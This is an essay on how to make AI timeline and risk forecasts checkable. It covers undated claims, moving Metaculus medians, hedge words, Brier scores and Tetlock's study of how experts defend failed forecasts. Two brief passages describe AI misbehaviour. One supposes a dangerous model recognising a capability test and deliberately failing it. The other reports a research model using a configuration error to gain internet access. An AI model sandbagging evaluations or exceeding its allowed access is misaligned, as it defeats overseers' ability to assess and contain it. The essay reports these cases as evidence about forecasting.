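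The youth of the science therefore justifies treating any threshold as provisional and leaving room for judgement in close cases, but it does not justify leaving the procedure unpublished. Google DeepMind promises to review its framework at least once a year, but it has not said what would show that the science is mature enough for fixed numbers, or when it expects that to happen.

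## Missing dates

"AGI will arrive" has the same defect as Randall's prophecy of a second coming, because it could come true on any day but no amount of waiting can refute it. A single AGI would refute "AGI will never arrive", but waiting can't confirm it. Many people who expect AGI, and many who dismiss it, hold claims of these two forms, so waiting can settle their dispute only if AGI arrives.

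The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that AI was impossible, because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, which amounts to "nobody can prove this statement within the system". The decades that followed without a human-level machine did little to support him, because they fitted equally well the view that such a machine was possible but very hard to build. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) suggest replacing conclusions like this with weaker ones that people could check, in this case that self-reference will cause problems in advanced AI that programmers will have to deal with.

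Adding a date makes it possible to prove either side wrong. "AGI will arrive by the end of 2035" and "AGI will not arrive by the end of 2035" are exact opposites, so on 1 January 2036 one of them will be false. "Soon" sets no such deadline. If a sceptic says in 2026 that AGI isn't coming any time soon, no year without AGI contradicts the claim, and if AGI arrives in 2036, the sceptic can say that ten years didn't count as soon.

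### What a quiet year is worth

Suppose hypothesis A gives AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving within ten years, and hypothesis B gives it 5 per cent. Both assume a constant yearly rate r, meaning that the chance is the same each year as long as AGI hasn't arrived yet. The probability of n quiet years is then (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.50 for ten years gives A a rate of about 6.7 per cent a year, and setting it to 0.95 gives B a rate of about 0.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio after n quiet years is

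0.50^(n/10) ÷ 0.95^(n/10).

The last column of the table applies to someone who began with even odds between A and B.

| Quiet years | Probability under A | Probability under B | Likelihood ratio | Probability of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 42% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 34% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 22% |
| 60 | 0.016 | 0.74 | 0.02 | 2% |

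One quiet year is therefore weak evidence, and an arrival is much stronger. If AGI came in the first year, the ratio would be about 13 in A's favour and the probability of A would jump from 50 to 93 per cent. (The calculation assumes that somebody would be there to notice the event, which is a harder assumption to make about extinction.)

Someone who holds A can also say "50 per cent within ten years" every January for decades without contradicting herself, because that is what a constant rate implies. A receding date therefore doesn't necessarily mean she has cheated. But as years pass without the event, her confidence in A relative to B has to fall. So does the probability she gives to the original deadline, which drops from 50 to 29 per cent after five quiet years.

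But if she had said only that AGI was coming, she could choose her rate after the fact. After ten years without AGI, she might say she had always meant 50 per cent within a century. At that rate, ten years without AGI are 93 per cent likely, so the likelihood ratio of her hypothesis to B is 0.98, and the probability of her hypothesis falls from 50 to just under 49.6 per cent. If she chooses 5 per cent within ten years, the same as B, it stays at 50 per cent. Nobody could show that she had changed her mind, and she might not realise it herself.

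### Forecasts that move

A forecaster who gives a date can still avoid being judged on it. Suppose she said in 2020 that there was a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2025, and in 2024 she began saying 2030. If she drops the earlier forecast without comment, her listeners will judge her on 2030, and in 2029 she can do the same again, so none of her dated forecasts ever counts against her. If she instead announces the change, keeps the old forecast on record and explains what she learned, the old forecast can still count against her, and other people can examine her reasons.

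Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has a long record of forecast dates that moved. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (Anthony, 2020) asked users to predict when a single system would first be able to do various tasks within the reach of a typical college graduate. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast fell from 2050 to January 2026 in about three years. After that, the median mostly moved later, until the autumn of 2026.

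| When forecasters gave it | Median date | Distance ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | About 30 years |
| 2022 | October 2042 | About 20 years |
| 2023 | January 2026 | Under 3 years |
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 months |

In the eleven months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median moved sixteen months later. Over the next three months, it moved almost a year earlier. The October median on Metaculus for a more demanding question about the first general AI system was 8 November 2030.

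Nothing happens on Metaculus when a median date passes. Metaculus keeps the weaker question open until a system qualifies or until 1 January 2200. *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised, tested* allows a system's arrival to be confirmed by a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers or, if people disagree, a vote by the question's author and two experts, but none of these can record a delay.

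The 2023 forecast's median of January 2026 gave the event only an even chance of coming by then, and good forecasters see about half of their median dates pass without the event. That the question was still open after January 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the forecast. The forecast had given this outcome a probability of 0.50, while a sceptic who gave the event a 5 per cent chance over the same period had given it 0.95. The ratio is 0.50 / 0.95, or 0.53, the same as for ten quiet years in the first table, and the dates forecasters chose later don't change it.

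A date can pass without agreement on whether the event happened. In the latest figures, from October 2026, the forecasters' lower quartile was 23 September 2026. They were therefore giving about a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system had already appeared, although nobody had ruled that one had.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has been more open about its revisions. *AI 2027* is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's own median when he and his co-authors began writing, as co-author Eli Lifland explained in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder was late 2029. The group defines this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, in the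 AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

One reason they gave was METR's newer measurements, which led Kokotajlo to shorten his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland to shorten his to 4.5. Outsiders can check that against METR's data. Another reason is harder to check. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need a time horizon of three years at an 80 per cent success rate, but he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, so at four months each, a simple extrapolation suggests that this judgement alone brought the date forward by about six months, out of a total shift of roughly a year and a half.

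In August, the AI Futures Project also compared the scenario with events and estimated that reality was moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's speed. It counted an expected consolidation of China's AI projects as a miss.

The largest revision came on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given such AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecast rested mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI perhaps responsible for 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to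 imply that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4 per cent chance. Because the group had published its distribution, readers can measure the error. If METR is right, the result would favour a rival forecast that had given it a 20 per cent chance over the model by a factor of at least five. METR's estimate is uncertain, since METR would not be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and AI's share of the acceleration is a guess. Still, the group now has a forecast that people can check at the end of 2027.

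In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He thinks people should have moved their dates months earlier, but also that past predictive failures matter less than what happens next. That last point holds for someone deciding what to do this month, who needs the best current estimate. But to judge how far to trust the estimate, readers have to look at how the forecaster's earlier ones turned out.

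### Always twenty years away

Long before any of these forecasts, people joked that human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala tested the idea on a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a timeline. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34 per cent) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39 per cent). The timelines of the 15 predictions that had already failed followed a similar pattern.

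One popular explanation is that a date at this distance is near enough to make a forecaster's work seem relevant, but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their career. Another, the Maes-Garreau law, is that experts expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for this law. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could test (22 per cent) fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

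Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was wrong. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that their public data had no column for expertise. They had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", which put Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, confirmed the mistake and attributed it to a misunderstanding of how he had coded the data. This removed the basis for the often repeated claim that experts and non-experts make the same predictions.

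The clustering remained after the correction, but it was weaker. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's correction, sorted the predictors into four groups, and Armstrong charted how far ahead each group's predictions fell. He found that 36 per cent of all predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54 per cent for researchers working specifically on AGI, 47 per cent for futurists, 27 per cent for other AI researchers and 13 per cent for everybody else. This band is wider than the original one, so the percentages aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, and the 27 per cent for other AI researchers is a weak cluster for a band of about fifteen years.

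AI Impacts also cleaned the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes removing survey results, duplicates and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, among other entries, and adding some that were missing. This left 65 predictions. If forecasters had all predicted the same calendar date, those writing a year later would have predicted one year less to wait, so the correlation between when a prediction was made and how many years ahead its date was would have been strongly negative. The actual correlation was 0.13, and people writing after 2000 allowed about as much time as those writing before.

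That is only thin evidence of a sliding deadline. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, so AI Impacts was not surprised that they were similar. The six predictions from before 1980 all had distances shorter than the median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6 per cent of the time. The earliest forecasters therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later ones. The predictors' ages had almost no correlation with the distance (−0.017), which is more evidence against the Maes-Garreau law. AI Impacts did not test whether Armstrong and Sotala's original findings held in the cleaned data.

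Even if forecasts always put AI twenty years away, that would not show that any individual had moved a date, because each decade could bring new people who say "twenty years" once. Kurzweil described his own prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029 as consistent. The record does count against the constant rate in hypothesis A. Someone who began in the 1950s with even odds between A and B would have given A a probability of about 2 per cent after sixty years without AGI. This is much weaker evidence about 2026, since hardly anybody thinks that AGI was as likely to arrive in 1965 as it is now.

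Unlike the earlier forecasts whose deadlines slipped, recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over eighteen months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd himself. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic.

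### Knowing the endpoint but not the date

Some forecasters say they know where AI is heading but not when it will get there. Barnett attributes to Yudkowsky the view that endpoints are easier to predict than the points in between. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict when a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but anyone can safely predict that it will decay within an hour. Someone playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win.

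Both examples, however, have a deadline. The half-life gives a probability of decay for every second, and an atom has less than one chance in a quintillion of surviving for an hour. If one did, physicists would have excellent reason to think they had the half-life wrong. The chess game ends the same afternoon. Physicists and chess players also have a long record of earlier atoms and games, while nobody has a record of earlier AGIs.

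The history of flight is a closer comparison. Leonardo da Vinci looked at birds and concluded that people could build winged flying machines, about four centuries before anybody flew a powered aeroplane. His reasoning was good, but birds showed only that flight was possible, not how quickly inventors would achieve it. Nobody could therefore tell from centuries of failure whether he was right, and a contemporary who insisted that such machines would never fly would have seemed equally right until 1903. Similarly, people argue that machines could exceed human intelligence because brains already show that matter can think. It is reasonable to believe this without a date, but the argument can't by itself justify an 80 per cent probability of AGI this century without some reason to expect a particular rate of progress.

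An undated claim also cannot justify urgency. Someone who wants governments to act this year must think that the event has a real chance of happening fairly soon, and someone who says that regulation can wait must think that the chance is small. Either could write down rough probabilities, spread over as wide a range of dates as their uncertainty requires. One forecaster might say 10 per cent within 5 years, 50 per cent within 25 and 90 per cent within 75. If this forecast and hypothesis B started at even odds, the forecast's probability of being correct would fall to 48 per cent after 5 years without the event, 36 per cent after 25 and 13 per cent after 75.

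As those numbers show, a forecaster can be honest and precise about their uncertainty over the date and still learn almost nothing from the first five years of waiting. One way to learn sooner is to forecast intermediate states as well. A climate scientist who forecasts the temperature in 2100 also forecasts the average for the 2040s, even though they can't forecast the weather on a given day in 2040. If a forecaster of AGI or catastrophe won't commit to a spread of dates or to any intermediate state, another decade of waiting will neither strengthen nor weaken the claim.

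## Open-ended hedges

A forecast can include a date and still be unfalsifiable. If a forecaster says "AGI could arrive by 2035" and it doesn't, the forecast hasn't been proven wrong, because the forecaster said only that it could. Such hedges are often honest, since nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Hedged claims differ in what would prove them wrong.

| Hedge | Example | What would contradict it |
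|---|---|---|
| Possibility word | "AI could cause a catastrophe by 2035" | Proof that a catastrophe was impossible |
| Vague probability word | "There is a real chance of AGI by 2030" | A long record of such forecasts, if the author says what share should come true |
| Range covering every outcome | "By 2030, progress may stall, continue or accelerate" | Nothing that anyone expects |
| "Cannot rule out" | "We cannot rule out that this model is dangerous" | A test sensitive enough to show that the danger is absent |

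### "Could" and "may"

The claim "AI could cause a catastrophe by 2035" is true whether the probability is 90 per cent or one in a million, because "could" only means that the probability is above zero. Reaching the end of 2035 without a catastrophe would not prove the claim false. Likewise, no number of years of rapid progress would disprove the sceptic's claim that "progress could hit a wall".

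Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay for his fellow CIA analysts, showed how broad the word "possible" is with a race that any of ten horses could win, including one with three legs. He still wanted to keep the word, without modifiers, but only for events that would matter and for which analysts have no evidence for any particular odds. It then warns the reader to make contingency plans. He added that the warning stops working if analysts have dulled the reader with many unimportant possibilities. He banned phrases such as "distinct possibility" because they imply odds without stating any.

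"Could" can also mean "is able to", which is much easier to test. As Kent noted, "the Soviets could develop such a radar" may describe what the Soviets are able to do. Similarly, "this model could break into a bank's network" may be a claim about the model's ability, which testers can check by letting it attack a copy of the network. If the model fails, however, the author can say they only meant that a break-in might happen one day.

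### What people mean by "likely"

A forecaster who says "likely" commits to more than one who says "could." One outcome can't refute a probability, but a long record can count against a forecaster whose "likely" events seldom happen. To judge that record, readers need to know how often "likely" events should happen.

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, whose board had agreed to the wording, what odds this meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent. No attack came, but nobody who had meant 80 per cent had to admit a mistake, because the board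 had published only the phrase.

For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers to find out how common this problem was. He asked them what chance out of 100 they thought each of 41 expressions conveyed. An expression counted as having an agreed meaning if at least 70 per cent of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one. The table gives some of the analysts' answers.

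| Expression | Most common answer | Answers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% |
| Likely | 70 | 83% |
| May | 50 | 73% |
| Could | 50 | 60% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 49% |

The analysts agreed fairly well about what "likely" meant, so not every probability word is as ambiguous as "serious possibility". Their agreement about "may" is less reassuring than it looks, because Wark recorded a range as its midpoint. An analyst who thought "may" covered anything from 10 to 90 per cent would have been counted as answering 50, so some of the apparent agreement could come from analysts who thought the word conveyed no odds at all.

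People outside the profession agree less, even when the author has defined the words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, defines "likely" as more than 66 per cent and "very likely" as more than 90 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers from a university community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, the volunteers gave their best estimate of the probability the authors intended, with lower and upper bounds. One group had no guide to the terms, another could open the IPCC's definitions at any time, and two more saw a numerical range beside each term.

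When the sentence gave no numbers, 53 per cent of the volunteers' best estimates fell outside the IPCC's definitions. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. Most of the mistaken estimates were too close to 50 per cent. For example, the IPCC defines "very unlikely" as less than 10 per cent, but the median reading was 33 per cent. Access to the definitions helped only a little. Printing the numbers in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the definitions to 41 per cent and the median reading of "very unlikely" to 17 per cent.

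The first 79 volunteers could only be assigned to the groups without printed numbers, so the assignment was not fully random. But a much larger survey had the same result. Budescu, Por and colleagues collected 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages for *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) says the survey produced almost 11,000 valid responses, and that in every sample people read the statements as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. About 27 per cent of people read the terms as the IPCC meant them, and 40 per cent did when they saw the numbers, according to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*.

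Printing a number therefore doesn't ensure that readers will understand the forecast, but it does let them check it later, whatever they first took the words to mean. This works only if the number represents odds, which it doesn't always. Dethier's *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (2023) argues that the IPCC's likelihoods express only how compatible the evidence is with a hypothesis, because the IPCC calculates them with two different kinds of statistics.

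Budescu and colleagues point out that the IPCC's vague terms also help to bridge disagreements among its authors. Similarly, someone who means 2 per cent and someone who means 60 per cent can both sign a statement that AI poses "a real risk" of catastrophe. This helps to build a coalition, but no later event can show which of them was right.

### The accuracy lost by using words

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30 per cent. They told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance of success", which he took to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) recount this story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*. They then test a common defence of such vague language, that world politics is too complex for numbers to add anything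 but false precision.

Friedman and colleagues took 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 people had made on 380 questions in geopolitical tournaments between 2011 and 2015. They replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a wider band and measured how much accuracy this lost. They used seven bands to represent a vocabulary running from "remote" to "almost certain", three to represent low, moderate and high confidence, and two to represent verbs such as "we believe", which convey only that a claim is probably true.

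They measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

(p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions. The table gives the median increase in the score after rounding. "Superforecasters" here are the top 2 per cent of performers each year.

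| Forecasts rounded into | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Seven equal bands | 1.2% worse | 10.2% worse |
| Three bands | 7.3% worse | 54.7% worse |
| Two bands | 22.1% worse | 141.7% worse |

Rounding forecasts into bands reduced the best forecasters' accuracy the most, because their forecasts were the most accurate to begin with. If a superforecaster gives an event 97 per cent and it happens, the score is 0.0009, where lower is better. With only two bands, the forecast becomes 75 per cent and the score rises to 0.0625, about 70 times as high.

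"Could" is even less precise, because it covers every probability from just above zero to certainty. Rounding every forecast to the midpoint of that range, 50 per cent, gives a score of 0.25 on every question, while the tournament forecasters averaged 0.153.

For ordinary forecasters, though, seven bands were nearly as good as exact percentages. Rounding slightly improved the median score for their most extreme forecasts, presumably because some of those forecasts were overconfident. An AI forecaster who thinks "63 per cent" is too exact can therefore say "between 55 and 70" without losing much accuracy. Kent came to a similar view after he and a colleague tried to define eleven levels of probability. They decided their evidence didn't support such fine distinctions and settled on five.

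Friedman and colleagues tested words against numbers only indirectly, by rounding percentages instead of asking people to forecast in words. The average forecast was also made only 76 days before its question closed. Forecasts of AI in 2035 may well need wider bands, but the tournament results are no reason to abandon bands altogether.

### Ranges that cover every outcome

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., February 2026), which draws on the advice of more than 100 experts, describes four plausible paths to 2030, developed with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Progress could stall, slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate until AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks. According to the report, experts have little consensus on which path is most likely. Only a decline in AI's abilities would fall clearly outside this range,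 and hardly anybody expects one.

Each path alone rules out much more than the full range does. If progress continues, AI systems in 2030 will complete many professional tasks that take people a month. If progress stalls, improvements hit fundamental limits after 2025. That is already hard to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in late 2026. But evidence against a stall doesn't count against the range, because the other three paths remain possible.

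Bengio and colleagues wanted policymakers to plan for several futures and were not trying to avoid a test. Kent had the same purpose in mind for a bare "possible". But a government with a limited budget also needs to know whether the chance of acceleration is 2 per cent or 50 per cent, because that affects how much it should spend on preparing.

The experts could attach probabilities without pretending to know more than they do. Bengio and colleagues cite a pilot study that did this for a narrower question, whether AI progress in the next few years could compress the advances of 2018 to 2024 into two years. The median answer was 20 per cent among AI forecasting experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. If both groups had just said "it's possible but unlikely", we wouldn't know they disagreed. Because they gave numbers, the outcome can be used to compare their forecasts. It would favour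 the experts' forecast by a factor of 2.5 if the compression happened, and the superforecasters' by about 1.15 if it didn't.

Suppose two forecasters, Alice and Bob, both say that AI progress "could accelerate sharply by 2030", and they agree on a panel to rule on whether it did. Alice means a 10 per cent chance and Bob means 70. If they publish only the word "could", both can claim to have been right whatever the panel decides. The first two rows of the table show the Brier scores they would get if they published their numbers.

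| Outcome | Alice (10%) | Bob (70%) |
|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates sharply | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| It does not | 0.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 of 20 events happen | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 3 of 20 events happen | 0.13 | 0.43 |

One ruling would still reveal little about their judgement, so the last two rows give their average scores if they make 20 forecasts about different events, with Alice saying 10 per cent each time and Bob 70. Bob beats Alice if more than eight of the events happen. But even if 12 happen, his score of 0.25 only matches what he would get by saying 50 per cent every time, so he beats Alice without showing any skill.

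The Brier score also removes the reward for hedging. If Alice believes 10 per cent, she expects an average score of 0.09 for saying so and 0.25 for saying 50 per cent instead. Someone who has no idea which of the four paths is most likely can give each of them 25 per cent. This forecast is as uncertain as the original range, but a better-informed forecast can beat it. If a rival gives 60 per cent to the path that progress actually takes, the result will favour the rival's forecast by a factor of 2.4.

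### "Cannot rule out"

AI developers often say that they "cannot rule out" that a model has some dangerous ability. This means only that testing has not shown the ability to be absent, so a developer that had run no tests could truthfully say it of any model.

Failing a test shows that an ability is absent only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Suppose a dangerous model would complete a simulated cyber attack in 5 per cent of attempts, while a harmless one never would. A tester who thinks a model is 30 per cent likely to be dangerous sees it fail ten times. A dangerous model would also fail all ten attempts about 60 per cent of the time, so the probability of danger falls only to about 20 per cent. A dangerous model would fail 100 attempts in a row only 0.6 per cent of the time, so 100 failures would lower the probability to about 0.25 per cent.

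More attempts help only if the test brings out what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues explain that results depend heavily on the prompts and examples that testers choose, which makes it hard to prove that a model lacks an ability. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a dangerous model recognised the test and deliberately failed, 100 failures would be no evidence of safety. The reassuring phrase "there is no evidence that this model is dangerous" has a similar problem, because it would be true after ten failures or if nobody had tested the model.

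Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that these make a model harder to misuse for catastrophic harm and make its weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, harder to steal. In a statement quoted in a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Anthropic called the step "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitively passed the threshold for these protections. The company worried that the model might help a novice make a far more destructive weapon than they otherwise could. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Safeguards at Anthropic*, but the company felt the model was close enough that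 "we can't rule it out".

Anthropic used this warning selectively. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under Level 2, and it ruled out that Opus 4 posed the greater risks of Level 4, according to Longterm Wiki. Outsiders could therefore infer from the warning that Anthropic thought Opus 4 was closer to the Level 3 threshold than Sonnet 4 was. But to dispute the warning, they would need to know which test results would have cleared Opus 4 and how often a dangerous model would produce those results.

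The decision to add protections could be sound without an answer to that question. Suppose the protections cost $10 million and would prevent $1 billion of harm if the model were dangerous. They are worth buying, on average, whenever the probability of danger is above 1 per cent. In the cyber example, they are worth buying after ten failures, when the probability is 20 per cent, but not after 100, when it is 0.25 per cent. The developer doesn't have to find out whether the probability is 2 per cent or 90, because it should buy the protections in either case.

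A developer that warns the public whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1 per cent will issue many warnings about harmless models, so its warnings are poor evidence for an outsider trying to estimate the danger. If it would issue a warning for 95 per cent of dangerous models and 80 per cent of harmless ones with similar abilities, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. An outsider who began with a 10 per cent probability of danger would raise it to just under 12 per cent. A warning would be stronger evidence if the developer warned less readily, but then more dangerous models would be left without safeguards.

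OpenAI's position on GPT-6 Astra went from "cannot rule out" in August 2026 to a firm Critical designation on 1 September. The August statement would have been just as true if OpenAI had cleared the model in September. The September designation could be wrong, and it would count against it if independent experts removed Astra's safeguards, tested the model on many well-protected systems and saw it repeatedly fail to find and exploit unknown flaws. The threshold's loose wording would still leave room for argument.

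Astra's designation is only one case, so it does not show that "cannot rule out" is usually a sign of real danger. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out misuse to help create biological weapons. Someone could record how many such warnings each developer later confirmed, withdrew or left unresolved. If a developer confirmed half of its warnings, outsiders would have reason to take the next one much more seriously than if it confirmed one in fifty. Unresolved warnings would not help them decide, so the record would be more useful if developers said when they expected to resolve each warning.

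## Conditions that can always be called unmet

A forecaster can give a date, a threshold and a probability and still avoid a verdict by making the forecast conditional. "If companies keep building larger data centres, AI will do most AI research by the end of 2028" has the form "if C, then E by date T", where C is the condition, E the event and T the deadline. If C holds and E hasn't happened by T, the outcome counts against the forecast. If C doesn't hold, the forecast is untested, like "this glass will break if you drop it" when nobody has dropped the glass.

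Conditional forecasts are often the most useful kind. A government deciding whether to limit data centres needs to know what will happen if it doesn't. But these forecasts are hard to test when the forecaster waits until after the deadline to decide whether the condition was met. Suppose she makes 20 conditional forecasts, each with a probability of 60 per cent, and only 6 of the events happen. If she then finds that the condition was unmet in 10 of the 14 failures and excludes them, her record becomes 6 out of 10, which matches the 60 per cent she forecast. Some of the ten exclusions may be correct, but she hasn't looked for unmet conditions among her six successes.

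With some conditions, a success can count even if the condition fails. If a forecast assumes that nobody slows AI down, and the event happens despite a slowdown, the forecast looks even better. But this means the forecast can succeed whether or not there is a slowdown, and can fail only if there isn't one. If a slowdown has an 80 per cent chance of happening, and the event has a 60 per cent chance without it and a 20 per cent chance with it, the forecast will succeed 28 per cent of the time, fail 8 per cent of the time and go unscored the rest of the time. In a series of such forecasts, about 78 per cent of those scored would be successes, although the forecaster gave the event only a 60 per cent chance without a slowdown.

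### How experts defend failed forecasts

For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 specialists over about two decades, on subjects such as the survival of the Soviet Union and the unity of Canada. When forecasts failed, he asked the experts how they explained the result. Few concluded that their view of the world was wrong. The same handful of explanations recurred, and Tetlock called them belief-system defences. The table applies four of them to a failed forecast of AGI by 2030.

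| Defence | What the forecaster might say | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The conditions were not met | "I assumed that investment would keep growing" | Investment fell below a level she had named beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | "A war cut off the supply of chips" | Progress matched her forecast until the war |
| It almost happened | "One model came very close" | A near miss on the test she had named |
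| Only the timing was off | "It will be here by 2033" | The intermediate steps came in the order she predicted, but late |

Experts who had been wrong used these defences more than experts who had been right, and the defences helped them stay confident. Tetlock could measure this because he had asked some experts beforehand how likely each outcome was if their own view was correct, and how likely it was if a rival view was correct. The ratio of those two likelihoods determines how much an expert should change their confidence once the outcome is known.

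An expert who is 80 per cent confident in her view might give an outcome a probability of 0.2 if she is right and 0.8 if her rival is. If the outcome occurs, her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that when a result surprised "foxes", who draw on many ideas, they changed their confidence by about 59 per cent of the prescribed amount. "Hedgehogs", who explain events with one big idea, changed theirs by 19 per cent of that amount. In the example above, a typical fox's confidence would fall to about 62 per cent and a typical hedgehog's to about 74 per cent. In some of the exercises, hedgehogs became more confident in their view after a result that should have made them less confident.

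Tetlock's experts also had a condition they rarely stated. Collins explains that they almost always calculated their odds by assuming that their own interpretation of the world was correct. If an expert says "80 per cent" on that assumption, is 70 per cent sure of her interpretation, and would give the event 30 per cent if her interpretation were wrong, her forecast should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 65 per cent. An expert whose forecast fails can always cite the failure as evidence that the condition was unmet.

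Tetlock accepted that an expert's defence of a failed forecast may be true. In October 1995, Quebec's voters rejected independence by 50.6 per cent to 49.4, so an expert who had predicted Canada's break-up had come close. But Tetlock was suspicious because experts used such arguments selectively. They readily agreed that history had nearly gone the other way when this excused their failed forecast, and resisted the idea when it threatened their theory. A forecaster who claims to have been almost right about Quebec should be equally ready to admit that a successful forecast was almost wrong if it depended on a few thousand votes.

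### Forecasts that assume nothing slows AI down

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had not been very clear whether its timelines were forecasts of when AI milestones would actually arrive, or of when they would arrive without obstacles such as government intervention. Its supplementary materials implied that it had allowed for slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some had explicitly left them out. If one of those earlier forecasts fails after a government slows AI down, readers won't know whether the forecaster had already allowed for the slowdown.

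The group decided to make its future forecasts conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is clearer but hard to meet. OpenAI announced in the same month that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic reported pausing some higher-risk training for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Taken literally, the condition was false within weeks, so a forecaster could already use it to excuse any later failed forecast.

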